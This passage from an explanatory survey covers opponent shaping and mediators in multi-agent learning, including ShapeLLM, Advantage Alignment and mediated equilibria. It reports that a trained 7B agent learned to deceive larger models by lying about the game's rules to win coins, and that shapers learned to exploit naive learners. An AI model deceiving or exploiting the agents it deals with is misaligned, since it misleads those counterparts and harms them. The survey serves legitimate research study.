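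PPO agents trained on the sum of all rewards no longer found the best outcome when there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment continued to do well with up to ten agents. Duque and colleagues suspect that as the number of agents grows, it becomes harder to work out how each agent's actions affected the total reward.

The selfish PPO agents spent too much on mitigation, and at the wrong times, which is puzzling because selfish agents in a social dilemma should spend too little. Advantage Alignment therefore seems to have done better through improved timing and coordination, not by persuading companies to bear a cost they would otherwise avoid.

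Besides the change to the advantage, the two methods also differed in parameter sharing. All companies under Advantage Alignment shared one set of parameters, as did all investors, while each PPO agent had its own. The researchers chose these arrangements because sharing made Advantage Alignment more stable and PPO worse. But companies with different owners would not normally share a policy, and a company that shares its policy with competitors can coordinate with them more easily. The researchers did not test other shaping methods in the full simulation, mainly because they considered them too slow or unsuitable for continuous choices such as how much to spend.

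## Language models trained to shape each other's learning

Most tests of opponent shaping used small networks, and in the simplest games an agent's whole strategy was five probabilities. The older methods don't suit language models. LOLA would need a derivative for every pair of a model's billions of parameters, and SHAPER keeps its memory in a kind of network that language models don't contain. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) therefore introduces ShapeLLM, which keeps SHAPER's long horizon but writes the memory into the prompt.

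### Two agents that learn at different times

In ShapeLLM, an agent called the shaper repeatedly plays against a naive learner. Both start as gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Each then trains with PPO by adjusting a small set of added parameters.

Training is divided into trials of five episodes, each 20 rounds long, which the agents play in five parallel copies of the game. The naive learner updates after every episode to raise its return per episode, while the shaper updates only after the fifth to raise its total return over the trial.

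Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma from the background section, the shaper loses 20 points by cooperating instead of defecting throughout the first episode. If the learner then cooperates 10 percentage points more often in the remaining 80 rounds, the shaper gains 80 × 0.1 × 3 = 24 points. Its net gain over the trial is 4 points, but an update after the first episode would reflect only the loss.

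Both agents' prompts list the payoffs and the moves in the last round. The shaper's prompt also counts how often each pair of moves has occurred since the trial began, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". These counts carry over from one episode to the next, so the shaper can track how the learner is changing. The counts omit the order of events but keep the prompt short. Each agent replies with a single token, such as C or D, and any other token brings a penalty.

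M-FOS trains its shaper against many learners, but Garcia Segura and colleagues appear to start both agents only once and train them together. Their results therefore apply to particular pairs of agents and don't show that a shaper could steer any new learner it met.

### Results in four games

The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one in the background section. In matching pennies, the shaper wins a point from the learner if their coins match and loses one if they differ. In the stag hunt, both agents get 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if neither does, while a lone hunter gets 0 and its partner gets 3. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

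| | Learner swerves | Learner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Shaper goes straight | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. These are the average payoffs per round:

| | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
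| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In every run of chicken between two naive learners, one driver swerved and got 1 while the other went straight and got 3. Which driver swerved varied between runs, so the averages don't show this split. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up not hunting.

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma show how often each agent cooperated. If the shaper cooperates with frequency p and the learner with frequency q, the formulas from the background section (1 − p + 3q for the shaper and 1 − q + 3p for the learner) match the results when p is about 0.03 and q is above 0.99. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly to about 0.03.

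### Which outcomes are equilibria

The outcomes in chicken and the stag hunt are both close to Nash equilibria. In chicken, a learner that stopped swerving would crash and get −5 instead of 1, and a shaper that started swerving would get 2 instead of 3. In the stag hunt, an agent that stopped hunting the stag would get 3 instead of 4.

In these two games, the shaper's influence only determines which equilibrium the players reach, and that may not take much skill. An agent that always went straight would teach a naive learner to swerve, and one that always hunted would teach it to hunt. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't compare the shaper with such fixed strategies, so it isn't clear that the shaper had to track the learner's progress to succeed.

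In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the shaper's payoff of 3.96 per round is more than it could get in any equilibrium of the repeated game. The learner got only 0.10 per round, but it must get at least 1 in any equilibrium because it can secure that much by always defecting. If the shaper cooperates at rate p and the learner at rate q, the learner's payoff is 1 − q + 3p. For this to be at least 1, the shaper has to cooperate at least a third as often as the learner, which limits the shaper's own payoff to 1 − 1/3 + 3, or 3.67.

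In matching pennies, the learner could have averaged 0 by choosing at random in every round. Instead, the shaper matched about 99.5% of the learner's moves, so they must have been almost entirely predictable from the shaper's prompt. The two outcomes that favour the shaper, both heads and both tails, occurred equally often, but an even split between heads and tails isn't enough for an equilibrium if the other player can predict each move.

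### Why the exploited learners did not escape

Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting in every run of the prisoner's dilemma, so the set-up does not prevent defection. The most likely explanation is that the learner stopped trying it. While the shaper still reciprocated, cooperating could benefit the learner, so it moved towards cooperation. Because it was naive, it did not account for the possibility that the shaper would later stop cooperating.

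By the end, cooperating lowered the learner's payoff by 1 point and could raise its payoff in the next round by only about 0.1, so the learner had an incentive to defect. But it had little evidence of this because it rarely defected. The payoffs suggest that it did so in no more than about one round in 200, and each update used 100 rounds.

The model's behavior before training may have made this worse. In a set of runs with different starting policies, the untrained learner cooperated again 75% to 89% of the time after it had cooperated and the other player had defected, assuming the published figures list the learner's own move first.

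Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, though. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the naive learner calculated its gradient exactly, without sampling, and DUOS still held it to 0.90 when it could have secured 1. That is much closer to 1 than 0.10 is, so sampling may make exploitation easier, although the shapers and payoffs also differed.

A longer memory might not have protected the learner either. Weis and colleagues' agents could see the whole game so far, and other agents still learned to extort them.

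The training settings partly explain the result in matching pennies. At the standard learning rate, two naive learners settled on predictable strategies, so Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth for this game. The shaper's learning rate was then more than twice the learner's, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it was only a tenth of the learner's. The shaper still updated a fifth as often as the learner. An agent that merely learned to predict such a slow opponent would also score well, so this result is the weakest evidence that the shaper influenced what the learner learned.

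It is also uncertain how long the exploitation would last. The shaper did just as well in games of 50 and 100 rounds, but both agents had stopped learning by then. With more training, the learner might eventually have escaped the exploitation through its rare defections.

### A shaper with a different reward

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried to make shaping benefit both agents in the prisoner's dilemma. They raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Defecting against a cooperator still gave the shaper 4, so the shaper now did best when both cooperated. They left the learner's payoffs unchanged, so the learner could still gain by defecting.

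Two naive learners with these payoffs ended in mutual defection. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper averaged 5.88 and the learner 2.86. These averages imply that both cooperated in about 95% of rounds and that the shaper defected against a cooperating learner in most of the others. On the original scale, the shaper would have scored about 3.03. The bonus therefore led it to give up almost a point per round compared with exploiting the learner.

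This may or may not be an equilibrium. The learner would gain a point by defecting once, so it depends on whether the shaper would punish the defection enough to outweigh that gain, which the average payoffs don't show.

A more obvious choice would be to reward the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs, but the researchers found that this moves the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. With that reward, cooperating in a single round adds 2 points to the shaper's score whatever the learner does, so the shaper gives up those points when it punishes a defector.

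### Extra information and different starting points

The shaper has more information than the learner, which alone might explain its success. To test this, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners the move counts for the current episode. That learner gained nothing from them in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies.

In chicken, the informed learner averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but this gap may not have come from shaping. The models already leaned towards this outcome before training, because their choices depended partly on which letters stood for the actions. When the researchers changed the opponent's letters, the informed learner got 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. A shaper that faced a learner with those same letters got 2.99.

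So information about the current episode isn't enough. However, the test doesn't separate the effects of the shaper's other two advantages, because the informed learner had neither memory across episodes nor a reward covering the whole trial. Papernotes' *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, an online summary of the ICLR 2026 conference version, reports a further test in the prisoner's dilemma, in which shaping failed without memory across episodes.

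Because the models were sensitive to which letters labelled the actions, the researchers varied the letters to create learners with different starting policies. They checked all 325 pairs of capital letters and picked pairs for which the learner initially chose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, these learners ended up with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points per round respectively, so the most cooperative learner did worst. The shaper got at least 3.95 points per round against each of them, and at least 0.96 in matching pennies and 2.95 in chicken.

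Rewording the prompt had more effect. With the payoffs in a table, the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53. When the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, both models started out choosing the same action almost every time, and in some runs both stayed stuck on it. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the researchers had to add a bonus for trying both actions. Even then, one of the five chicken runs ended with both drivers swerving.

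In these tests, each shaper trained from scratch against the learner it was meant to exploit, and the researchers adjusted its settings for different games and learners because the defaults gave inconsistent results. The tests show that shaping works against varied learners with suitable tuning, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar learner outside the laboratory may get only one attempt, without a chance to retrain or adjust its settings.

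### Agents that exchange messages

An agent that can only answer C or D can influence others only through its moves. Piche and colleagues let agents talk in a ten-round game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests add up to more than ten, the agents share the coins in proportion to their requests. The hands and requests then become public.

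The agents do best together if they are honest and leave all the coins to whichever of them values the coins more. Together they then earn 100 points per round, an average of 50 each. If the agent with the losing hand also asks for all ten coins, it gains 5 points but its partner loses 50. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5.

Naive learners ended up telling each other the truth about their hands but still asking for all the coins, so being able to talk did not make them cooperate. Piche and colleagues compared these greedy agents with agents trained on the sum of both rewards and agents trained with Advantage Alignment. All three were versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows their average points per round after training.

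| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards did best when playing each other but were easy to exploit. The Advantage Alignment agents acted greedily when their partner did and went back to cooperating when their partner cooperated. Their average of 41.6 includes two of eight training runs in which the agents became greedy, so the six successful runs must have averaged about 46.

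Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new naive learners against them. These learners came to cooperate, because greedy play didn't earn them more reward. As in ShapeLLM, one agent's behaviour determined what another learned, but here both benefited.

The difference probably comes from training. ShapeLLM's shaper maximised its own return against a naive learner, and exploiting that learner was the best way to do so. Advantage Alignment favours reciprocity by design, and its agents trained against current and earlier versions of themselves. They still took more than their share from partners that always cooperated. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test two shapers against each other. Such matches might also have ended in cooperation, as they sometimes do with small networks.

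The same naive training worked against much larger models that did not learn. The 7-billion-parameter agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by lying about the rules. When it held scissors and the larger model held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model gave way. In a single run, an agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano similarly. Both larger models used little reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B used it for arithmetic instead of checking for deception. Because the larger models' parameters never changed, this is deception and not opponent shaping.

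Advantage Alignment may not transfer easily to other models. When Piche and colleagues applied their Qwen settings to Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's outputs became malformed.

### Does size matter?

ShapeLLM's success with a 2-billion-parameter model doesn't show whether larger models would be better at shaping others or at resisting being shaped. According to Papernotes, the conference version adds tests with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is even smaller.

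Researchers have trained larger models to bargain. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter agent that learned to persuade and earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. This is influence over the terms of a deal, not over what the other side learns. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports less success with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that trained against GPT-4.1. Imitating examples made these models selective about which deals to accept, but reinforcement learning then pushed them towards closing deals.

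*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) comes closer to testing whether language models can resist being shaped. They play as a seeker or a hider against an opponent that anticipates how another agent will learn. The larger model did no better in this game. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as the seeker and −11.1 as the hider, while the version with 72 billion scored −13.0 and −16.1. Asking for more reasoning effort didn't help consistently either.

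## Paying learning agents to reach a better equilibrium

An agent can shape another agent's learning only through its own moves. A mediator that can hand out rewards can influence learning more directly, by changing how much each choice is worth to the agents while they learn. The main concern is how long the mediator must keep paying. In some games a temporary bonus is enough, because it leads the agents to an outcome they have reason to keep after the bonus ends.

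### A bonus that can stop

In the stag hunt from the background section, two agents get 5 each if they hunt together and 2 each if they both gather. If the other agent hunts with probability q, hunting earns 3q − 2 more than gathering on average, so it is the better choice only when q is above 2/3. At q = 1/3, hunting earns 1.67 on average and gathering earns 2.67, so a bonus of more than 1 for hunting would make it the better choice.

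In one example, two naive learners each start with a 1/3 probability of hunting. At each step, each learner changes that probability by 0.1 times the advantage of hunting over gathering. A mediator gives an extra 1.5 points to any agent that hunts.

| Step | Each agent's probability of hunting | Advantage of hunting without the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
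| 1 | 0.38 | −0.85 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.65 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.40 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −0.07 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.36 | not needed |

After five steps, both agents hunt with probability above 2/3, and the mediator can stop paying them. Each now hunts often enough to make hunting worthwhile for the other, and whenever one hunts more, the other's incentive to hunt grows. Four steps later, both always hunt.

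If the agents play once per step, the mediator pays about 7 points in total. The two agents gain a combined 6 points per play by hunting together instead of gathering, so two plays make up for the expense. A bonus of 3 would have cost less, about 5 points in total, because it needs only two steps. Most of a weak bonus only offsets the agents' incentive to gather.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus works only while it remains in place. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) compared the two games, along with chicken, using slightly different payoffs. Its planning agent learned to hand out rewards and punishments by looking one step ahead at how the players would update, as LOLA does. The table shows how likely mutual cooperation was at the end of training.

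| | No planner | After 4,000 episodes with the planner | After 4,000 more without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner had to stay in place. Once defection was rare, though, it switched from rewarding cooperation to punishing defection, so it seldom had to intervene.

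### Steering as a planning problem

Huang and colleagues study a mediator that has a fixed number of updates, T, to move the agents. Before each update it sees their policies πₜ and adds a non-negative bonus uₜ to their ordinary rewards r. The agents then learn:

πₜ₊₁ ~ f(· | πₜ, r + uₜ)

Here f is the agents' learning rule, which may involve chance. Such agents are "Markovian", meaning that their next policies depend only on their current policies and rewards. Many policy gradient learners are Markovian, but a learner that keeps a running total of all its past rewards is not.

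The steering gap is the amount by which the final policies fall short of the best possible value of the mediator's goal, such as the agents' total payoff. The steering cost is the sum of the expected bonuses. The mediator looks for the strategy that maximises

β × (value of the final policies) − (steering cost)

averaged over all the learning rules it considers possible. A larger β makes it spend more to close the gap. Huang and colleagues prove that if β is large enough, the best strategy has a small gap even under the least favourable rule, provided that some strategy can achieve a sufficiently small gap.

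They also prove that such strategies exist for natural policy gradient, a common learning rule. With enough updates and large enough bonuses, the mediator can get as close as it likes to the best value of its goal from any starting point where the agents give every action a nonzero probability. The target doesn't have to be an equilibrium. However, the result covers only the policies right after the last update, because that is all the steering gap measures. A mediator could bring two agents to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with almost no gap, and they would begin to leave it as soon as they learned without the bonus.

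When the mediator knows the learning rule, it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The state is the agents' current policies and the remaining time, and the action is the bonus. Huang and colleagues trained a mediator this way for the stag hunt, with 500 updates and bonuses up to 10. The mediator led the agents to hunt from starting points where they would otherwise have learned to gather.

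In another version, two agents with neural-network policies moved around a small grid with a stag in one corner and hares in the opposite one. This mediator could not see the policies, so it relied on recordings of recent play. The agents went for the hares without payments and for the stag with payments.

### When the mediator has to infer the learning rule

A real mediator may not know how the agents learn, and it can't reset them to try again. Huang and colleagues let their mediator practise on simulations of every candidate learning rule, but give it only one run with the real agents.

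If there are only a few candidate learning rules, the mediator can track the probability of each and base the bonus on those probabilities as well as on the agents' policies. In one test, the learning rates of stag hunt agents varied around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A mediator that starts by considering both rules equally likely should give the slower one a probability of 62% after observing a rate of 0.7, and 92% after five such observations.

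The next table compares this adaptive mediator with two that assume a fixed rule. A mediator succeeds if it brings the agents' total payoff to within 0.01 of the maximum of 10.

| Mediator | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
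| Adapts | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Adapting saved a quarter of the cost with fast learners but failed 13% of the time with slow ones. A mediator whose main goal is the outcome would have done better here by assuming that the learners were slow.

With many candidate rules, tracking the probability of each takes too much computation, so the mediator first chooses the bonuses that reveal the most about the agents, then acts as if the most likely rule were true. Huang and colleagues tested this with ten agents that the mediator was trying to steer toward the same action. Some were "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly when the expected bonus exceeded a threshold, and so collected payments for longer. For example, with a threshold of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 1, an expected bonus of 0.75 lowers an agent's average learning rate from 1.5 to 1.0.

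Each of the ten agents could have one of two thresholds or none, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. An avaricious agent looks normal until the bonus exceeds its threshold, so the mediator has to pay large bonuses for a while to identify the agents' types. Planned exploration identified them almost perfectly within 30 updates, while random bonuses took more than 300. Once the types were identified, the gap and the cost were close to those of a mediator that had known the types from the start. But this mediator could see a sample of every agent's learning rate at each update, which the owners of real agents would have little reason to disclose.

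### Bargaining between learners

The payer may also be a party affected by the agents' behaviour. According to the Coase theorem, parties can bargain their way to the outcome with the highest total payoff if property rights are clear and bargaining costs little. Textbook versions assume that everyone knows all the payoffs. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption for two players who repeatedly face the same choice. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the idea to situations that change with the agent's actions.

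Imagine a factory upstream of a fishery:

| | Factory earns | Fishery earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty process | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Clean process | 2 | 7 | 9 |

A factory that learns from its own earnings settles on the dirty process, and 3 points are lost in every round. Scheid and colleagues prove that, without payments, the total loss in cases like this grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The fishery can prevent this loss by paying the factory slightly more than 3 points to use the clean process.

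At first neither side knows this number. The fishery can find it by offering 5 for a long batch of rounds. If the factory mostly chooses the clean process, the fishery offers 2.5 in the next batch. If the factory mostly goes back to the dirty process, the fishery tries 3.75. Each batch halves the range, so ten batches narrow it from 10 points to about 0.01. The batches have to be long because the factory is still learning and makes mistakes.

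Once the fishery knows how much it must pay for each of the factory's actions, it learns which action leaves it best off after paying. This action also gives the two the highest joint total. The fishery has to make up whatever the factory gives up, so it keeps the joint total minus the 5 points the factory could earn anyway. The fishery therefore keeps 9 − 5 = 4 points with the clean process and 6 − 5 = 1 point with the dirty one.

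In Helou's model, the agent's actions also affect what happens later, as when pollution builds up. The smallest payment that makes the agent willing to take action a in state s is

τ*(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after an action, and the maximum is over all its possible actions a′. The payer first searches for this amount in every state and for every action. In the second phase, it runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on its own rewards minus the payments.

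### What the welfare theorem requires

Helou's theorem concerns welfare regret, the total amount by which the two sides' joint payoff falls short of the best possible over T episodes. It relies on three assumptions:

1. The agent learns reasonably well. Its own regret, which is the reward it misses compared with a good fixed policy, grows no faster than T^κ, with κ below 1.
2. Every state comes up often, about T^α times in each batch.
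3. The batches are long enough for the precision of the search. If the payer wants to know the payments to within T^(−β), then α must lie between κ and 1, and β/α must be below 1 − κ.

Welfare regret then grows no faster than T^α + T^γ + T^κ, apart from logarithmic factors, where γ describes how quickly the payer learns in the second phase. All three exponents are below 1, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero and the two sides approach the best joint payoff. The loss may shrink slowly; with κ = γ = 1/2 and α = 3/4, making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many episodes. Scheid and colleagues obtain the same exponent of 3/4 when the upstream player uses a standard learning algorithm.

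As written, though, Helou's first assumption is too weak for the conclusion. It measures the agent's regret against the policy that would be best for it without payments. A factory that ignored every offer and always used the dirty process would have no regret by this measure, even though no payment could make it switch. The assumption has to measure regret against the best response to the payments on offer, as Scheid and colleagues do.

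A second problem is that Helou limits regret over the whole run, while the payer draws conclusions from single batches. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, past payments can affect a learner's behaviour long after they stop. A learner that has so far outperformed every fixed action can also choose badly for many rounds before its total regret becomes positive. Scheid and colleagues avoid this by assuming low regret within every batch in which the payments stay constant. Their result for a single repeated choice is therefore better supported than Helou's extension, which needs at least these two corrections.

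Zhang, Chen and colleagues' own method needs no such assumption about batches. The payer keeps adjusting its payments to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent learns to raise it. Whenever one action looks best, the agent moves towards it and the payer cuts the payment for it. Over time, the average payments make all actions equally attractive, so the differences between them show how much the agent prefers one action to another. In the factory example, the average payment for the clean process would be 3 points higher. The method works for several agents and for any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, but only in games with a single payoff table.

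In Helou's simulation, an agent that learns by trial and error moves along a line. It can go fast, which pollutes, or take a detour, which takes longer but cleans up pollution. The payer offers the same subsidy for the detour in every state. The agent took the detour more often, pollution fell and the joint payoff rose. This shows that a suitable subsidy works, but the simulation does not test the two-phase method or show that a payer can find such a subsidy while both sides are learning.

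### Who pays and who gains

Huang and colleagues' mediator spends its own money. For example, it could be a government that subsidises a new technology until enough people use it. Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move rewards from one agent to the other. It still achieved mutual cooperation 91.4% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 69.2% of the time in the stag hunt, where results varied widely between runs. Such a planner can't make hunting together more attractive to both agents at once, because it can't add money.

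When the affected party pays, it keeps almost all of the gain. The fishery goes from 1 to almost 4, while the factory stays at about 5. If the fishery had a right to clean water, the factory would have to buy permission to pollute. The fishery would demand at least 6, but the factory would gain only 3 from the dirty process, so the river would stay clean. The factory would then earn 2 and the fishery 7. The total is 9 in both cases.

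Agents can also pay each other without any outsider. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies users who decide in advance what their agents will pay other agents for certain actions. In the prisoner's dilemma from the background section, A's user could promise B's agent slightly more than 1 point whenever it cooperates. B's agent then learns to cooperate while A's keeps defecting, so A gets almost 3 and B gets just over 1. B's user can do better by making the same promise to A's agent. Both agents then cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each user gets 3. Neither user gains by withdrawing the promise, because the other user's agent would go back to defecting.

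Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, equilibrium payments leave neither player worse off than they would be without payments. This guarantee doesn't extend to third parties. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders' agents can pay one another to bid low, and the seller's revenue may fall to almost zero.

### Learners that hold out

The mediator in the stag hunt could stop paying after spending about 7 points because gradient learners don't turn back once they pass the threshold, but other learners might. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that each agent's average regret shrinks to zero. It proves that, under this assumption, no fixed total budget is guaranteed to work, however large.

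The proof uses a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. The agents play the bad one whenever it is an equilibrium under the current payments. If the payments rule it out, the agents choose actions that cost the mediator more than half a point. A mediator with a budget of 100 can cover this at most 200 times, after which the agents return to the bad equilibrium permanently. These exceptions are too few to affect the agents' average regret much.

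Steering becomes possible again if the total budget can grow with the number of rounds, T. The mediator offers a small bonus for the target action, plus compensation whenever other agents fail to play their part, which costs nothing if they all do. The target action is then better than any other by at least the bonus, whatever the others do, so an agent with low regret can't keep avoiding it. The average payment per round falls roughly as T^(−1/4), so with 16 times as many rounds, the average halves but the total is 8 times as large.

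None of these agents holds out on purpose. The avaricious agents follow a fixed rule, and the stubborn ones in the proof are a worst case that the assumption allows. But a factory that understood the fishery's search could hold out deliberately. By refusing every offer below 5.5, it would convince the fishery that the clean process costs 5.5. The fishery would still pay, since 7 − 5.5 is more than 1, and the factory would earn 7.5 per round instead of 5. The factory gives up 2 points per round while it refuses a batch of offers at 5, but it keeps receiving the higher price after the search ends.

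This bluff changes only how the total is split, unless the factory holds out for more than 6, in which case the fishery stops paying and the total falls back to 6. Scheid and colleagues assume low regret in every batch, which rules out the bluff because a factory that meets this assumption can't keep turning down profitable offers. An agent trained to maximise its return over the whole run, as many opponent-shaping agents are, would have a strong incentive to learn the bluff.

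## A mediator that agents may allow to act for them

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that pays agents to cooperate has to keep paying, but it can achieve the same result without payments if the agents let it choose their actions. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this kind of mediator in 2006. It commits to a rule in advance, and each agent then decides whether to let the mediator act for it. The mediator doesn't recommend actions, pay agents or restrict their options. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* gives brokers and the routers in communication networks as everyday examples.

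### Making commitment an equilibrium

Ivanov and colleagues say that an agent "commits" when it lets the mediator act for it. In their prisoner's dilemma, both agents get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner gets −5. The mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both commit. If only one commits, the mediator defects for it. Committing becomes a third option:

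| | B defects | B cooperates | B commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defects | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| A cooperates | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| A commits | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

If B commits, A gets 2 by committing too, 0 by defecting and −5 by cooperating on its own. The same holds for B, so both committing is a Nash equilibrium. When a mediator's rule makes it an equilibrium for everyone to commit, the result is called a mediated equilibrium.

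The rule works like the grim rule in a repeated game, but it needs only one round because the mediator acts after learning who has committed. An agent that commits can't be exploited, since the mediator cooperates for it only if the other agent has also committed.

Naive learners also have a reason to commit. If B commits with probability m, A gets 2m more on average by committing than by defecting, so A's gradient points towards committing whenever m is above zero. But if B always defects, A gets 0 either way. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and agents that never try the mediator may never find out that it helps.

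### Deviations by groups

A strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no group of agents can all gain by changing their strategies together. Mutual defection in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is not a strong equilibrium, because both agents gain if both switch to cooperation. Mutual commitment in the table above is one, since no outcome gives both agents more than 2. Tennenholtz calls this a strong mediated equilibrium.

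Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in symmetric games, where all agents have the same options and the same payoffs from them, some mediated equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total payoff. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues illustrate how in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*. In a version of their example, ten computing jobs each choose one of two machines. The fast machine handles up to nine jobs without delay, but if all ten use it, each waits one minute. The slow machine always takes 1.1 minutes. Each job does better on the fast machine whatever the others do, so all ten choose it and wait a minute.

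If all ten jobs commit, the mediator picks one at random and sends it to the slow machine. Each job then waits 0.11 minutes on average. If any job refuses, the mediator puts all the others on the fast machine, so the job that refused waits at least a minute. All ten therefore prefer to commit, and the total wait falls from 10 minutes to 1.1.

This can fail when agents differ. Davis and colleagues studied two jobs of different sizes on machines whose delays grow in proportion to their load. Even in the best mediated equilibrium, the total delay, weighted by job size, can be 21% above the minimum.

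Strong equilibria are harder to achieve than ordinary ones. In a symmetric game with n agents, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff and prevent deviations by groups of up to k agents whenever k! divides n. Tennenholtz notes that the Israeli parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so in such a game a mediator could make it stable against groups of up to five. (Members can't actually hand over their votes, but they might promise to follow the mediator's rule.)

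### Training the mediator

Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediators follow fixed rules, which someone has to work out. People may not know a good rule for a complex game, so Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator by policy gradient, alongside the agents. The agents are self-interested learners that can take their usual actions or commit to letting the mediator act for them. Those that commit form the coalition, and the mediator's policy depends on who is in it and what they observe. Unlike LOLA, the method doesn't assume that agents follow a particular learning rule, only that they become more likely to do what benefits them.

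The simplest version, called the naive mediator, maximises the coalition's total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, this was enough to produce cooperation. After training without a mediator, both agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator, they committed to it about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate 98% of the time when both committed and 1% when only one did.

In other games, agents may do better outside the coalition. The constrained mediator therefore has to satisfy two conditions. Let Vᵢ(C) be agent i's expected return when the coalition is C:

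- Joining must pay. For agents in the coalition, Vᵢ(C) must be at least Vᵢ(C without i).
- Staying out must not pay. For agents outside it, Vᵢ(C with i) must be at least Vᵢ(C).

Both conditions need to hold only on average over coalitions, because agents decide before they know who else will commit. The mediator can always satisfy these conditions by doing what the agents would have done on their own, but then it makes no difference to the outcome.

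To enforce the conditions, the mediator gives each agent i one weight for when it is in the coalition, λᵢ, and another for when it is outside, μᵢ. These weights are called Lagrange multipliers. When the mediator chooses an action for member i, it tries to maximise

(total reward of all members) + λᵢ × (reward of i) − (sum of μⱼ × reward of j over all outsiders j)

The weights change during training. For members, the rule is

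log λᵢ ← log λᵢ − α[Vᵢ(C) − Vᵢ(C without i)]

where α is a learning rate. If agent i would do better by leaving, the bracket is negative, so λᵢ grows and the mediator gives more weight to that agent's reward. If joining already pays, λᵢ shrinks towards zero. Similarly, μⱼ grows as long as agent j does better by staying out, which makes the mediator less willing to do things that benefit j.

### Free-riding in the public goods game

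When there are three or more agents, one that stays outside the coalition can free-ride, meaning it benefits from the others' cooperation. This can't happen with only two agents, because if one stays out, the coalition has a single member and the mediator does what is best for that member.

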